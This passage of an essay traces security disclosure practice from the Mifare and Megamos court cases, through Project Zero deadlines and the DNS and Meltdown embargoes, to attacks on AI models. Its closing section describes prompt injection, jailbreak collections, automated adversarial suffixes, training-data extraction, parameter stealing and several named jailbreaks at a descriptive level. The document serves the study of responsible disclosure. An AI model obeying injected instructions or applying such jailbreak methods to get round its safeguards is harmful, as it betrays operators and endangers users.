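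The Radboud researchers were more careful than the MIT students. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) wrote that it privately informed NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008, as soon as it had demonstrated the attack, and then withheld further details. In June it sent NXP the paper it planned to present in October at a conference in Málaga. When NXP objected, the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP refused, according to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine.

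In July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to ban the paper. The judge briefly silenced the researchers while considering the case, then ruled for them on 18 July, and the presentation went ahead in October as planned. In DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008), NXP's director said he had wanted more time for extra security measures. But the company said some customers would need years to replace their systems, so a delay of a few months could not have protected everyone.

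A ban would not have kept all the research private either. During the dispute, readers of *Transit Card Maker Sues Dutch University to Block Paper*, published by Princeton's CITP, pointed out that a related paper on practical attacks against the same chip was already online.

### The cash machine that waited a year

Barnaby Jack, a researcher at Juniper Networks, found a way to make an ATM dispense cash on command. He was going to demonstrate it at Black Hat in 2009, but Juniper withdrew the talk. According to CSO, ATM manufacturers had made legal threats.

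Jack gave the talk in 2010, after he had left Juniper, and made his machine dispense money onto the stage. He had told the manufacturers about the flaws early enough for them to have remedies ready. Juniper's withdrawal had delayed the demonstration by a year, which was useful because Jack and the manufacturers used the time to get the machines repaired.

### Volkswagen and two views of responsible disclosure

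The benefit of delay was less obvious with Megamos Crypto, a chip in car immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting without the right key. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands found a weakness in the design of the chip's secret encryption algorithm. They had recovered the algorithm from the software of Tango Programmer, a device for making car keys that anyone could buy for about €1,000.

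In November 2012 the researchers told EM, the chip's manufacturer, about their attack and offered to help with a replacement. Their paper was due to appear at the USENIX Security conference nine months later, in August 2013. Volkswagen, which used the chip, learned of the paper only in May and sought an injunction from the English High Court. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction against publishing the full paper, and the researchers withdrew their talk. The paper appeared in 2015 with a small cut.

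In both the Dutch and English cases, academics had found a weak design in a chip that was already in millions of products and that the owners could not easily update. They had warned the chip's manufacturer privately and planned to publish at an academic conference about seven months later in the Dutch case and nine months later in the English one. Both judges ruled quickly, before a full trial, and accepted that a ban would restrict free expression.

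The Arnhem judge began with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* explains that Article 10 allows a restriction only for a pressing social need, which must be convincingly demonstrated. According to Computable (2008), NXP had not convincingly shown that publication would create security risks in the short term. The judge also rejected the argument about damage, because in his view NXP's losses came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article about it. He found that publication would help people take measures against the risk and that the researchers had acted with due care.

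Birss paid far more attention to where the algorithm had come from. He thought the company behind Tango Programmer had probably misappropriated a trade secret and that the researchers should have realised it. He also held it against them that they had not agreed to wait longer once Volkswagen asked. He thought responsible academics would have done so, although he accepted that it was not the researchers' fault that Volkswagen heard so late. He called their appeal to responsible disclosure a "mantra" and a "self-justification".

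In a paper quoted at length by barnoldlaw (2013), the lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson argued that Birss had misunderstood responsible disclosure in his judgment. His definition included telling the manufacturer in advance but omitted the publication date, which the researcher sets at the outset so that nobody in the supply chain can stall. Without that date, a researcher who insists on publishing looks stubborn. They put the usual wait at six weeks for software and six months for hardware, so Garcia's team had been generous. They also noted that the judge had accepted that the algorithm could be obtained in other ways without permission, such as by reverse-engineering the chip for about €50,000.

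The clearest legal difference between the cases is the source of the algorithm. NXP had little basis for the same complaint because, as the researchers pointed out in SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008), clones of its chip had been on sale since 2004. A court has good reason to care whether someone is passing on a stolen secret, but the algorithm's source doesn't affect how dangerous a paper is, because a car thief can use the algorithm equally well whoever first extracted it.

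Volkswagen was also a more sympathetic claimant than NXP. The Arnhem judge's point about damage is strong against the company that designed the chip, but weaker against a customer that bought it and learned of the flaw months after its supplier did. It doesn't address the concerns of transit operators or car owners, who had no part in the design. Volkswagen wanted only the algorithm removed from the paper, whereas NXP wanted to stop publication altogether. In 2008, Radboud had looked reasonable because it offered to let someone else set the publication date, while Garcia's team seemed to Birss to be going ahead regardless.

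The burden of proof probably mattered most. Nobody could say how soon criminals would use either paper. In Arnhem this uncertainty counted against the company, which had to show a convincing risk. In London it counted more against the researchers, who had to explain why they couldn't wait a little longer when so many cars were at risk. A short wait often sounds reasonable at an interim hearing because publication can't be undone, but the London wait lasted two years and led to only a small cut to the paper. Arnhem's approach is better when a researcher has given long notice and has a legitimate source. The English judgment is a sensible warning to find out who else depends on a component and tell them early.

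### The Tor talk

In 2014, Carnegie Mellon's lawyers stopped a Black Hat talk called "You Don't Have to be the NSA to Break Tor," which was billed as showing a cheap way to unmask Tor users. Black Hat's *A Schedule Update* (2014) named the speaker as Alexander Volynkin, a CERT researcher, and quoted the lawyers as saying that the university and its institute had not yet approved his materials for public release.

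No vendor is known to have asked for the withdrawal. According to eWeek, the Tor Project, which develops the software, said it had not requested it and still had questions for Volynkin. The project had seen some material informally but not the slides. The cancellation left Tor's users in an awkward position, because anyone could learn from the talk's title that a cheap attack existed, while Carnegie Mellon, Volynkin's employer, was withholding the explanation. The university had not obstructed Felten's talk in 2001, but Felten wasn't its employee.

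### How much did the pressure achieve?

| Case | Lever | Who came under pressure | What stayed back | What became public anyway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard, 2003 | Court order under anti-hacking and trade secret law | Two students; a first letter went to the organisers | The talk | The attack, in print since the year before | Apology, community service and an end to the research |
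| Cisco and ISS, 2005 | Employer's veto, then a copyright and trade secret suit | Lynn and Black Hat | The exploit, by Lynn's own choice | The talk itself; slides online soon afterwards | Agreed permanent injunction |
| HID, 2007 | Patent claim | IOActive, the speaker's employer | Schematics and source code | The general weakness, already in HID's literature | IOActive cancelled the talk |
| MBTA, 2008 | Computer crime suit | Three students and MIT | The talk, the software and a later report | Slides and a confidential report, within days | Judge lifted the order after ten days |
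| NXP, 2008 | Request for an injunction | Jacobs and Radboud University | Nothing, after a brief gag | The paper, in October as planned | Court refused the ban |
| Cash machines, 2009 | Manufacturers' legal threats | Juniper, the speaker's employer | The talk, for a year | A live demonstration in 2010 | Manufacturers had remedies ready |
| Volkswagen, 2013 | Trade secret claim | Three researchers and two universities | The algorithm, for two years | The paper's title and general claim | Paper published in 2015 after a small cut |
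| Tor, 2014 | Employer withheld approval | The speaker | The talk | Its title and general claim | Institution withdrew the talk |

In all eight cases the public learned that a flaw existed, and a lawsuit usually made it better known. Companies had more success keeping the technical details private, at least for a while. HID kept Paget's code from the audience, and Volkswagen kept the algorithm out of print for two years. But some of the most dangerous material stayed private because the researchers chose not to release it. Lynn left out his exploit, and the MIT students never published their software. Suing researchers who are already withholding details may reveal more than the talk would have, as it did in the MBTA's case.

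Delaying a talk led to a fix only when someone used the time to make one. The one-year delay of Jack's talk worked because the manufacturers knew about the flaws and could repair them. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed how to take control of a Jeep remotely, and CSO reports that they had told Chrysler well in advance, so it could patch the flaw before the conference. Cisco, by contrast, already had a fix and wanted Lynn to wait a year for a new version of its operating system, which he believed would make a self-spreading attack possible for the first time. According to Paget, HID had known about the flaw in its cards for at least two years, so more time alone was unlikely to change much. When the flaw is in chips already installed in cards or cars, even a long delay protects only the customers who can replace them.

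Talks were easier to stop through the speaker's employer than through the speaker. ISS, IOActive, Juniper and the Software Engineering Institute each withdrew a talk without a court order, whereas in the other four cases, which involved students and academics, the company had to go to court. An employer has more to lose than a speaker, since it has assets worth suing for and business relations with the vendor. It also gains less from the talk, which mostly brings fame to the speaker. And it can stop a talk without a legal claim, by refusing to release the material or threatening dismissal. ISS even claimed to own Lynn's slides, and he could give his talk only by resigning.

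Universities are employers too, but most want their staff to publish. Radboud fought NXP in court alongside Jacobs and won. Students can be more exposed, since a university may not regard their case as its own. Anderson said that MIT's interests were aligned with the students' but that its lawyers were not representing them. The EFF represented him and his friends, who had no large legal budget of their own. Blackboard's opponents also had a lawyer but still accepted terms that barred them from studying the system.

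### The threats nobody heard about

All of these cases are known because the pressure became public, usually after a conference had announced the talk. If a company persuaded a researcher to drop a talk before submitting it, that would leave no torn pages or court file. The record is therefore biased towards pressure that failed or at least attracted attention, so it can't support the popular view that suppression always backfires. It also leaves out friendly cases, in which a vendor asked for a few more weeks and the researcher agreed.

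The public record is incomplete. Reuters' *Hacking talks that got axed* (2013) listed four examples and left out both Blackboard's students and Jack. In 2008 the researcher Charles Edge said he had cancelled a Black Hat talk on a weakness in FileVault, Apple's disk encryption. According to CSO, he said he had signed confidentiality agreements with Apple and could not discuss the matter further, while the organisers said they had never officially scheduled the talk. Apple did not need to sue him or have pages torn out, and the public would probably never have heard of the agreements if Edge had not mentioned them to a journalist.

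## 2000 to 2025: how deadlines and embargoes became normal

Many of the disputes over conference talks were about whether the researcher had given the company fair warning. In 2000 there was no agreed definition of fair warning, so a pseudonymous researcher, rain forest puppy (2000), tried to write one in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. He told Bugtraq's readers that vendors kept saying they were "never given a chance", or cited an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. He said he would follow his own rules from then on, and he invited others to use or change them.

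That October rain forest puppy announced a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), which he called less strict about timing and stricter about communication. The finder emails the vendor and should publish if no reply comes within five working days. A vendor that replies must send an update at least every five working days. In return, the finder should help reproduce the problem and should wait if the vendor gives good reasons for needing time. Vendors should credit finders, but he strongly discouraged payment and anything else that people could mistake for extortion. He also thought it futile to announce a flaw without its details, since other researchers would then find the flaw and might not follow his rules.

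Under RFPolicy, a vendor could keep a flaw quiet for a long time by writing regularly and sounding sincere. CERT/CC closed that gap the same month by setting a deadline. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It could move the date, for instance if attackers were already using the flaw or the fix required changing an established standard. The finder only had to report the flaw. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

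The 45-day deadline remains in force. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls it "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and argues that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. Some users still hear before others, because CERT/CC gives early warning to people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including its sponsors and critical infrastructure sites that it thinks are at risk.

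The international standards body ISO gave vendors their own guidance in ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014). It recommends that a vendor acknowledge a report within seven calendar days, investigate it and tell the finder the result. Under the standard, finders should try to inform the vendor or a coordinator, though it allows for some who won't. A second edition came out in 2018, and the US standards body adopted it as ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019). It requires a vendor's disclosure policy to include only a preferred way to make contact, and a timeline is optional. The standard is useful to a company that has never received a report, but it can't settle a dispute over disclosure dates.

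### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set the best-known deadline. In 2014 it created Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies', and publishes the details after 90 days. According to Project Zero (2019), the team's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

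Under the new rule, the finder sends the vendor a detailed technical report, and the vendor has 90 days to get a fix to users, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In 2015 Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix nearly ready, because some had missed the deadline by a day or two when their monthly updates fell just after it.

Later changes mostly concerned vendors that finish early. Suppose a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20. Until 2019 Project Zero could publish the details at once. Willis (2020) then announced a trial in which the team waited until day 90 regardless, so that patching sooner would give a vendor's users more time to install the patch. Vendors did not patch much faster, and they still worried that details would come out before most users had updated. Willis (2021) therefore gave users a separate 30 days from the fix, which in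 this example means publication on day 50. He admitted that the extra secrecy would make it harder for defenders to judge the risk and test the patch. He also expected to shorten both periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept "90+30" until November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team then went back to a flat 90 days, due to fall to 30 by 2028, because AI had made both finding flaws and analysing patches much faster.

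In July 2025 Project Zero added an early announcement to its disclosure process (Willis 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report, and the deadline. This was meant to help companies that build on other companies' components, such as a phone maker that may not know its chip supplier has a fix waiting. A notice that some flaw exists in a large product gives an attacker very little to work with, though rain forest puppy would have objected to it.

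Google is an awkward enforcer of deadlines because it competes with many of the companies it imposes them on. Ian McKellar raised this objection in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), adding that half the flaws listed under the new trial were in Google's own products. He thought Project Zero's credibility depended on holding Google to the same rule.

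### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

By its own count, Project Zero made 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures are encouraging, but it is unclear how much the deadline contributed. There is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, and companies also improved their security in those years for other reasons.

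Some of the early figures are also skewed in vendors' favor. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the deadline for 85% of the 154 bugs fixed so far, and for 95% of those both filed and fixed since the previous October. The second group could include few slow fixes, because a bug had to be fixed within about four and a half months to be counted. Over the following decade, the share fixed within 90 days, without the grace period, was again about 85%. These numbers are consistent with a large early improvement followed by vendors working to the deadline, but they don't prove it.

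The economists Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) provide better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to estimate the chance that a vendor would patch a still-unpatched flaw at a given moment, before and after disclosure. After allowing for the severity of the flaw and the type of vendor, they found that disclosure multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half. Open-source vendors were quicker than others, and vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

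The researchers could not assign disclosure at random, though. Finders may publish early when a flaw is easy to understand, and such flaws may also be easy to fix. The data came from the early 2000s, and a quick patch isn't necessarily a thorough one. The study also measured the effect of actual publication, which is stronger than the effect of a future publication date. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Arora, Telang and Xu, examines deadlines in a theoretical model. Vendors in the model typically patch later than is best for society because their customers bear part of the losses from attacks, so a public-minded coordinator can do good by shortening the wait.

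Faster patches help less if publication brings more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell when the flaw was already public. The jump probably occurred because attackers learned from the patch, which is a reason to give users time to install it. But decoys mostly catch attackers who try many machines, so the study is weak evidence about skilled intruders with one target.

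Project Zero also argues that publishing the few flaws that aren't fixed by its deadline barely helps attackers. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws, and the team's reports typically describe only one. Anyone able to find the others could probably have carried out the attack without the report. The argument is plausible for the complicated software that Project Zero studies, but it doesn't hold for a flaw that is dangerous by itself and easy to use.

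### The DNS flaw of 2008

A deadline can be enough when only one vendor has to fix a flaw. When many vendors share the flaw, they also have to coordinate with each other, because the first patch may show attackers what to look for in the other vendors' products. Kaminsky faced this problem in early 2008 with DNS, the system that translates website names into computers' numerical addresses.

Kaminsky, who worked at IOActive, had found a practical way to make DNS servers accept false addresses, so that an attacker could send people to the wrong site without their noticing. The flaw was in the design of DNS, and MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* notes that it was not clear how to fix it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, who warned him never to discuss it on a mobile phone again.

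They called a secret meeting at Microsoft's campus in Redmond on 31 March. Sixteen experts and vendors' representatives came, and Santa Clara Magazine reports that many did not know why they were there until Kaminsky spoke. The group agreed on a fix that made forged answers in general much harder to pass off as real. Because the fix was so general, it did not directly reveal Kaminsky's method.

The vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that a serious flaw existed but withheld the details until his talk at Black Hat on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then, so that network operators would have about a month to install the patches.

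Keeping silent was a lot to ask of people who had made no promise and whose job was to work out such flaws. In *Re*, a message to the security mailing list Dailydave, Bejtlich (2008) compared the request to Cisco's torn pages because it drew attention to what it was meant to hide. He also had to advise managers, who could not weigh the cost of emergency patching if they were only told to "trust Dan". Someone replied in the thread that operators did not have to rely on Kaminsky alone, because a group of DNS specialists had heard the details and been alarmed.

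On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), a guess about the DNS flaw. He approved of nearly everything Kaminsky had done, including withholding the details, but did not believe that a ban on discussion gave anyone more time. Flake was not a DNS specialist, and CGISecurity (2008) quoted a report that he had needed a beginner's text to learn the subject. This suggests that less scrupulous people could have done the same.

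Later that day, a fuller explanation appeared on the blog of the security firm Matasano. Kaminsky had told its co-founder Thomas Ptacek the details in confidence. A participant in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?* (2008) concluded that Ptacek had prepared the post for August and somebody had published it by mistake. Matasano quickly removed it, but copies had already spread. In an apology quoted by CircleID, Ptacek wrote, "We dropped the ball here."

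Researchers disagreed about whether Matasano had leaked anything. Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak*, argued that Flake already had 95% of the attack and that someone would soon have supplied the rest. Parity (2008), in *Re*, replied that until Matasano's post, nobody outside Kaminsky's circle could tell whether Flake had found the same attack. Matasano had promised not to confirm whether he had. Parity's argument is better, because a correct guess is much more useful once someone who knows the answer has confirmed it.

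The public had 13 of the planned 29 days to install the patch before the details came out, and working exploit code followed within two days. On 24 July AT&T was still testing the patch, according to a statement that Donelan (2008) discussed in *Re*, a post on a network operators' mailing list. A company that runs a large part of the internet has good reason to test a patch, so operators like AT&T needed the full month.

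Kaminsky still judged the effort a success, and in his slides, *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008), he estimated that it had protected hundreds of millions of users. He also recorded that the first outsider had found the flaw in about two days, and declared the idea of a bug that nobody can work out from its patch "officially discredited". The details of the flaw stayed secret for more than three months while only the vendors knew it existed, but for less than two weeks after Kaminsky announced it and gave everyone a patch to study.

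### Meltdown and Spectre

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre was longer and involved far more companies. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero reported this family of processor flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts carrying them out. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but they leave traces that a malicious program could use to read data it isn't allowed to access. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected nearly every modern processor.

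Nobody could redesign the chips within 90 days, and operating systems needed deep changes to work around their flaws. Project Zero extended its deadline, and the embargo lasted 216 days, the longest of the exceptions the team lists.

The chipmakers largely decided who else would be told. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and a small group of Linux developers knew in time to prepare, and Google protected its own cloud before the announcement. Many smaller cloud companies learned from the news, although their customers shared processors with strangers just as Amazon's did. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were told only in late December, and those of its relative OpenBSD were not told at all. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told Chinese companies, including Lenovo, before it told the US government. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone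 exploiting the flaws.

CERT/CC was left out too, although it had coordinated such cases for almost 30 years. Its first public note advised people to replace their processors, which was impractical, and it soon changed the advice to installing updates.

The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but Linux developers had to prepare part of the fix in public. In autumn 2017 the developers began discussing a large change to how Linux separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. They rushed the change through even though it slowed computers down, so observers suspected a serious security reason. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked them not to apply the change to AMD's chips and explained what kind of memory access those chips prevented, which was a strong hint about what Intel's chips allowed. On 2 January The Register reported that the change was needed because of a design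 flaw in Intel's chips. Outside researchers were soon reproducing the attack, and Google and the other finders published on 3 January.

The disclosure came six days early, but that did less damage than the choice of whom to tell in advance. The large companies that had been told had most of their fixes ready, while those left out had to start from nothing. The long preparation didn't guarantee good patches either. In late January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly. Wider testing might have caught the problem, but it would also have increased the risk of a leak.

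It was hard to decide whom to include in the embargo. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. However, a company that builds on someone else's component also has duties to its own customers. According to the 2014 edition of the ISO standard, such a company may be legally required to inform them before its supplier has a fix. Because the flaw was in almost every computer, any embargo list would either unfairly leave out affected companies or include so many that it risked a leak.

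### How likely is rediscovery?

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. By the time Meltdown became public, two other teams, at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus, had found it independently. The flaw had been in Intel's chips for about 20 years. Two large studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how common such rediscovery is.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, studies more than 200 exploits for previously unknown flaws. A private group collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years before someone else's work made them public. In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

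In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were reported independently by more than one party within a year.

Each study has a bias that helps explain the gap. RAND's collection came from one group, which had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. The researchers also could not count rediscoveries that the second finder kept secret, so the true rate was probably higher. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers invite reports and often pay for them, so many people were searching the same code with similar tools. Their rate may be too high for obscure software. Their data also include only reported flaws, and an attacker has no reason to report one. Neither figure is therefore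 a direct estimate of how often criminals or spies find a flaw during an embargo.

A simple model turns such figures into a risk for an embargo of any length. Suppose that other people find the flaw at a constant rate *r* per year, however long it has already stayed hidden. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of *T* years is then

P = 1 − exp(−*rT*).

The rate *r* differs slightly from *p*, the probability of rediscovery within a year, and is given by *r* = −ln(1 − *p*). RAND's 5.7% gives a rate of about 0.059, and a probability of 20% gives about 0.223. A 90-day embargo lasts about 0.247 years, so the risk of rediscovery during it is about 1.4% using RAND's figure and about 5.4% using the higher one. For the 216-day embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, the risks are 3.4% and 12.4%.

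These numbers suggest that waiting 90 days for a patch is reasonable for most flaws, but they assume a constant rate of rediscovery, which is doubtful. Among Android flaws, Herr and colleagues found that 20% had a second finder within 90 days, nearly four times what a constant rate of 20% a year would predict. By 120 days the share had risen only to just over 21%. Rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the first find, perhaps because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same flaw at about the same time. If so, the early weeks of an embargo are the riskiest, and a short deadline removes less of the risk than the formula suggests.

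The rate can also change during the embargo. A vague announcement or a public patch raises it sharply, as Kaminsky learned, and so does a second researcher's published guess. The model also leaves out leaks, although each additional company in an embargo adds people who might talk or, as at Matasano, publish something by accident. And it covers only the time after the finder reports the flaw, but an attacker may have been using the flaw for years by then. Willis wrote that Project Zero regularly came across such cases.

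Finally, the probability of rediscovery does not measure the harm that follows. A second finder might report the flaw to the vendor, which does no damage, or use it against a hospital, which may do a great deal. Even a 1.4% chance may be too high to accept without warning users if attackers could do disastrous harm with the flaw, but 12% may be tolerable for a minor one.

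## 2014 to 2026: how attacks on AI models came to be presented

When Google set up Project Zero in 2014, machine learning researchers had just begun to publish attacks, with no waiting period. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which first appeared in December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers (programs that identify what a picture shows) mislabel pictures by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. They had no real vendor to warn, because the classifiers were research models and hardly anyone's money or safety depended on the labels.

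### Publishing at once, with code

Machine learning researchers had other reasons to publish attacks quickly. They usually post papers online before anyone has reviewed them. They compare methods on shared test sets, so they have little use for a result that nobody else can rerun. Anyone who proposed a defence also had to show that it withstood the best known attacks, and from 2016 researchers could download many of these in CleverHans, a free software library. People building sturdier classifiers therefore needed the attacks themselves, whereas an administrator reading Bugtraq could usually manage with a patch.

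*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is a strong example of this custom. The three examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted, and fully or partly broke seven of them. They published the attacks within days of the conference's decisions and months before it met. The inventors of the defences may have been embarrassed, but no known product relied on their work. Delaying publication would mainly have let other researchers keep building on flawed ideas.

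Attacks on deployed systems were rarer, and vendors did not always take them seriously. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported a conventional software flaw in Tesla cars and showed that stickers on the road could make a car's lane-keeping system steer into the wrong lane. According to the lab, Tesla replied that it had already patched the software flaw and that it did not consider the stickers a real-world concern, because a driver could take over at any time.

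Releasing code is still a mark of quality in the field. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys fifty papers, most of them on attacks, and assesses them with eight questions. One question is whether the researchers released code or some other means of reproducing the work, but none is about whether they warned the company whose model they attacked.

### Language models meet the public

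Language models brought the two customs together, awkwardly at first. In May 2022 Preamble, a small security firm, privately told OpenAI about what people now call *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model is processing and the model follows them instead of its operator's. Preamble then kept quiet, as a software researcher might have. In September Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples of the same weakness on Twitter, and other users soon tried it on live products. Preamble then published its own account, after four months of silence that had not led to a general fix.

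OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and users began trading jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared over the following year. Researchers who presented a jailbreak were now adding to a large public supply, and could no longer assume that nobody used the model.

### The disclosures of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automatic way to generate jailbreaks on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT and its rivals. The New York Times reported that the researchers had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic earlier the same week. They released both the paper and its code, reasoning that the method was simple, that similar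 ones had appeared before and that any determined team would have found it.

According to Wired, the companies blocked the specific attacks in the paper but had no general fix, and Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said the team had thousands more attacks. Delaying publication longer would therefore probably not have produced a fix. Releasing the code is harder to defend on those grounds, because it let people who could not have written it generate new jailbreaks, which blocking the published examples did not stop.

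Two weeks later, at DEF CON 31 in August 2023, the companies took part in an attack on their own models. More than 2,200 people each spent 50 minutes trying to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave, using laptops the organisers provided. The White House supported this public *red-teaming* exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The developers could learn from the conversations at once, but the Associated Press reported that the public would have to wait until about February for the findings. The organisers published a report and data in 2024. Everyone had agreed beforehand that the results would be published, so nobody had to negotiate over a finished talk. The recording industry's watermark contest of 2000, by contrast, had bound its winners to secrecy.

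Milad Nasr and colleagues adopted Project Zero's 90-day deadline for *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which showed how to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training text, including personal details. They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days after the report. They also sent a draft to the developers of the open models they had studied. They blacked out personal details in their examples but revealed the prompt.

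The researchers warned that blocking this prompt would not fix the underlying problem, because the model would still have memorised the text. The software industry had designed the 90-day deadline to allow time for patches. Here it gave OpenAI time to block one way of extracting the text, a partial measure that still offered users some protection before the method became widely known.

Carlini and colleagues withheld more in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024). They could recover a small part of a commercial model's parameters through ordinary queries. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any of its parameters, and deleted what they had taken once the company confirmed the result. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their systems in response. At OpenAI's request, they left out one number, the internal width of GPT-3.5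 Turbo.

Three days later, Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California, who had worked independently on the same weakness, published an estimate of the number. The secret was fairly harmless, but this was a clear case of rediscovery, and the first finders' restraint had protected OpenAI for less than a week.

Many of Nasr's and Carlini's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. Soon developers were announcing jailbreaks that affected both their own models and their rivals'. Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking* in April 2024, after briefing other developers and academics in confidence and adding defences to its own models. It said it wanted to speed up work on a remedy and encourage developers to share such findings, and it expected others to discover the method anyway. Microsoft described a jailbreak called Crescendo the same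 month and another, Skeleton Key, in June. Microsoft had told the other affected providers about both. It included sample wording in the Skeleton Key announcement and recommended its own filtering products as protection.

A developer that finds such a flaw is well placed to tell its rivals, because it knows whom to contact and has no reason to fear its own lawyers. It can also fix its own product first and choose the publication date. Outsiders cannot easily check whether its rivals had enough time, and neither company said publicly how much notice it had given.

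| Case | Who heard beforehand | Time before publication | What stayed private | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Days | Little | Method and code |
| DEF CON 31, August 2023 | The eight developers, which supplied the models | Months | The conversations, at first | Report and data in 2024 |
| Nasr and colleagues, November 2023 | OpenAI; open-model developers saw a draft | 90 days | Personal details | Method, including the prompt |
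| Carlini and colleagues, March 2024 | Every service known to be vulnerable | Long enough for OpenAI and Google to respond | The width of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Method |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Other developers and academics | Not stated | Little about the method | Method and measurements |
| Microsoft, June 2024 | Other affected providers | Not stated | Little about the method | Method and sample wording |

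### Jailbreaks on launch day

Some people outside the laboratories publish attacks without notifying the model's developer first. The best known of them posts on X as Pliny the Prompter and often announces a jailbreak within hours of a model's release, with screenshots of forbidden answers. He also keeps a public collection of prompts, sorted by company. In May 2024 he released a jailbroken version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI soon removed it.

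Pliny told VentureBeat that year that he disliked being told what he couldn't do. He said he also wanted people to see what current models could do and to recognise that guardrails were largely futile. He thought jailbreaks also unlocked useful answers that models needlessly refused. Other practitioners have milder motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models and found that they were driven mostly by curiosity and fun, with some concern about harm. Some jailbreakers also reject the secrecy terms of companies' reporting programmes.

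Pliny's argument about awareness resembles the case for full disclosure, but screenshots would raise awareness nearly as well as a working prompt. The prompt also lets anyone check that the jailbreak works, which matters when a company has just advertised its new model as hard to jailbreak. Publishing on launch day has some advantages too, because few businesses depend on the model yet and its developer is probably watching closely. But the developer has had no chance to respond. On social media the credit goes to whoever posts first, so a jailbreaker who waits 90 days risks losing it to someone who posts their own version within the week.

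Scholars have started to treat such posts as publications. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares a well-known jailbreak to coercive control in abusive relationships. It reproduces the jailbreak's text and names its creator, on the grounds that he publicly takes credit and calls his work research. The researchers reasoned that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts but are little studied elsewhere, so publishing them would help defenders more than attackers. This is a fair argument for publishing a prompt that everyone can already find, but it doesn't bear on whether the creator should have posted it in the first place.

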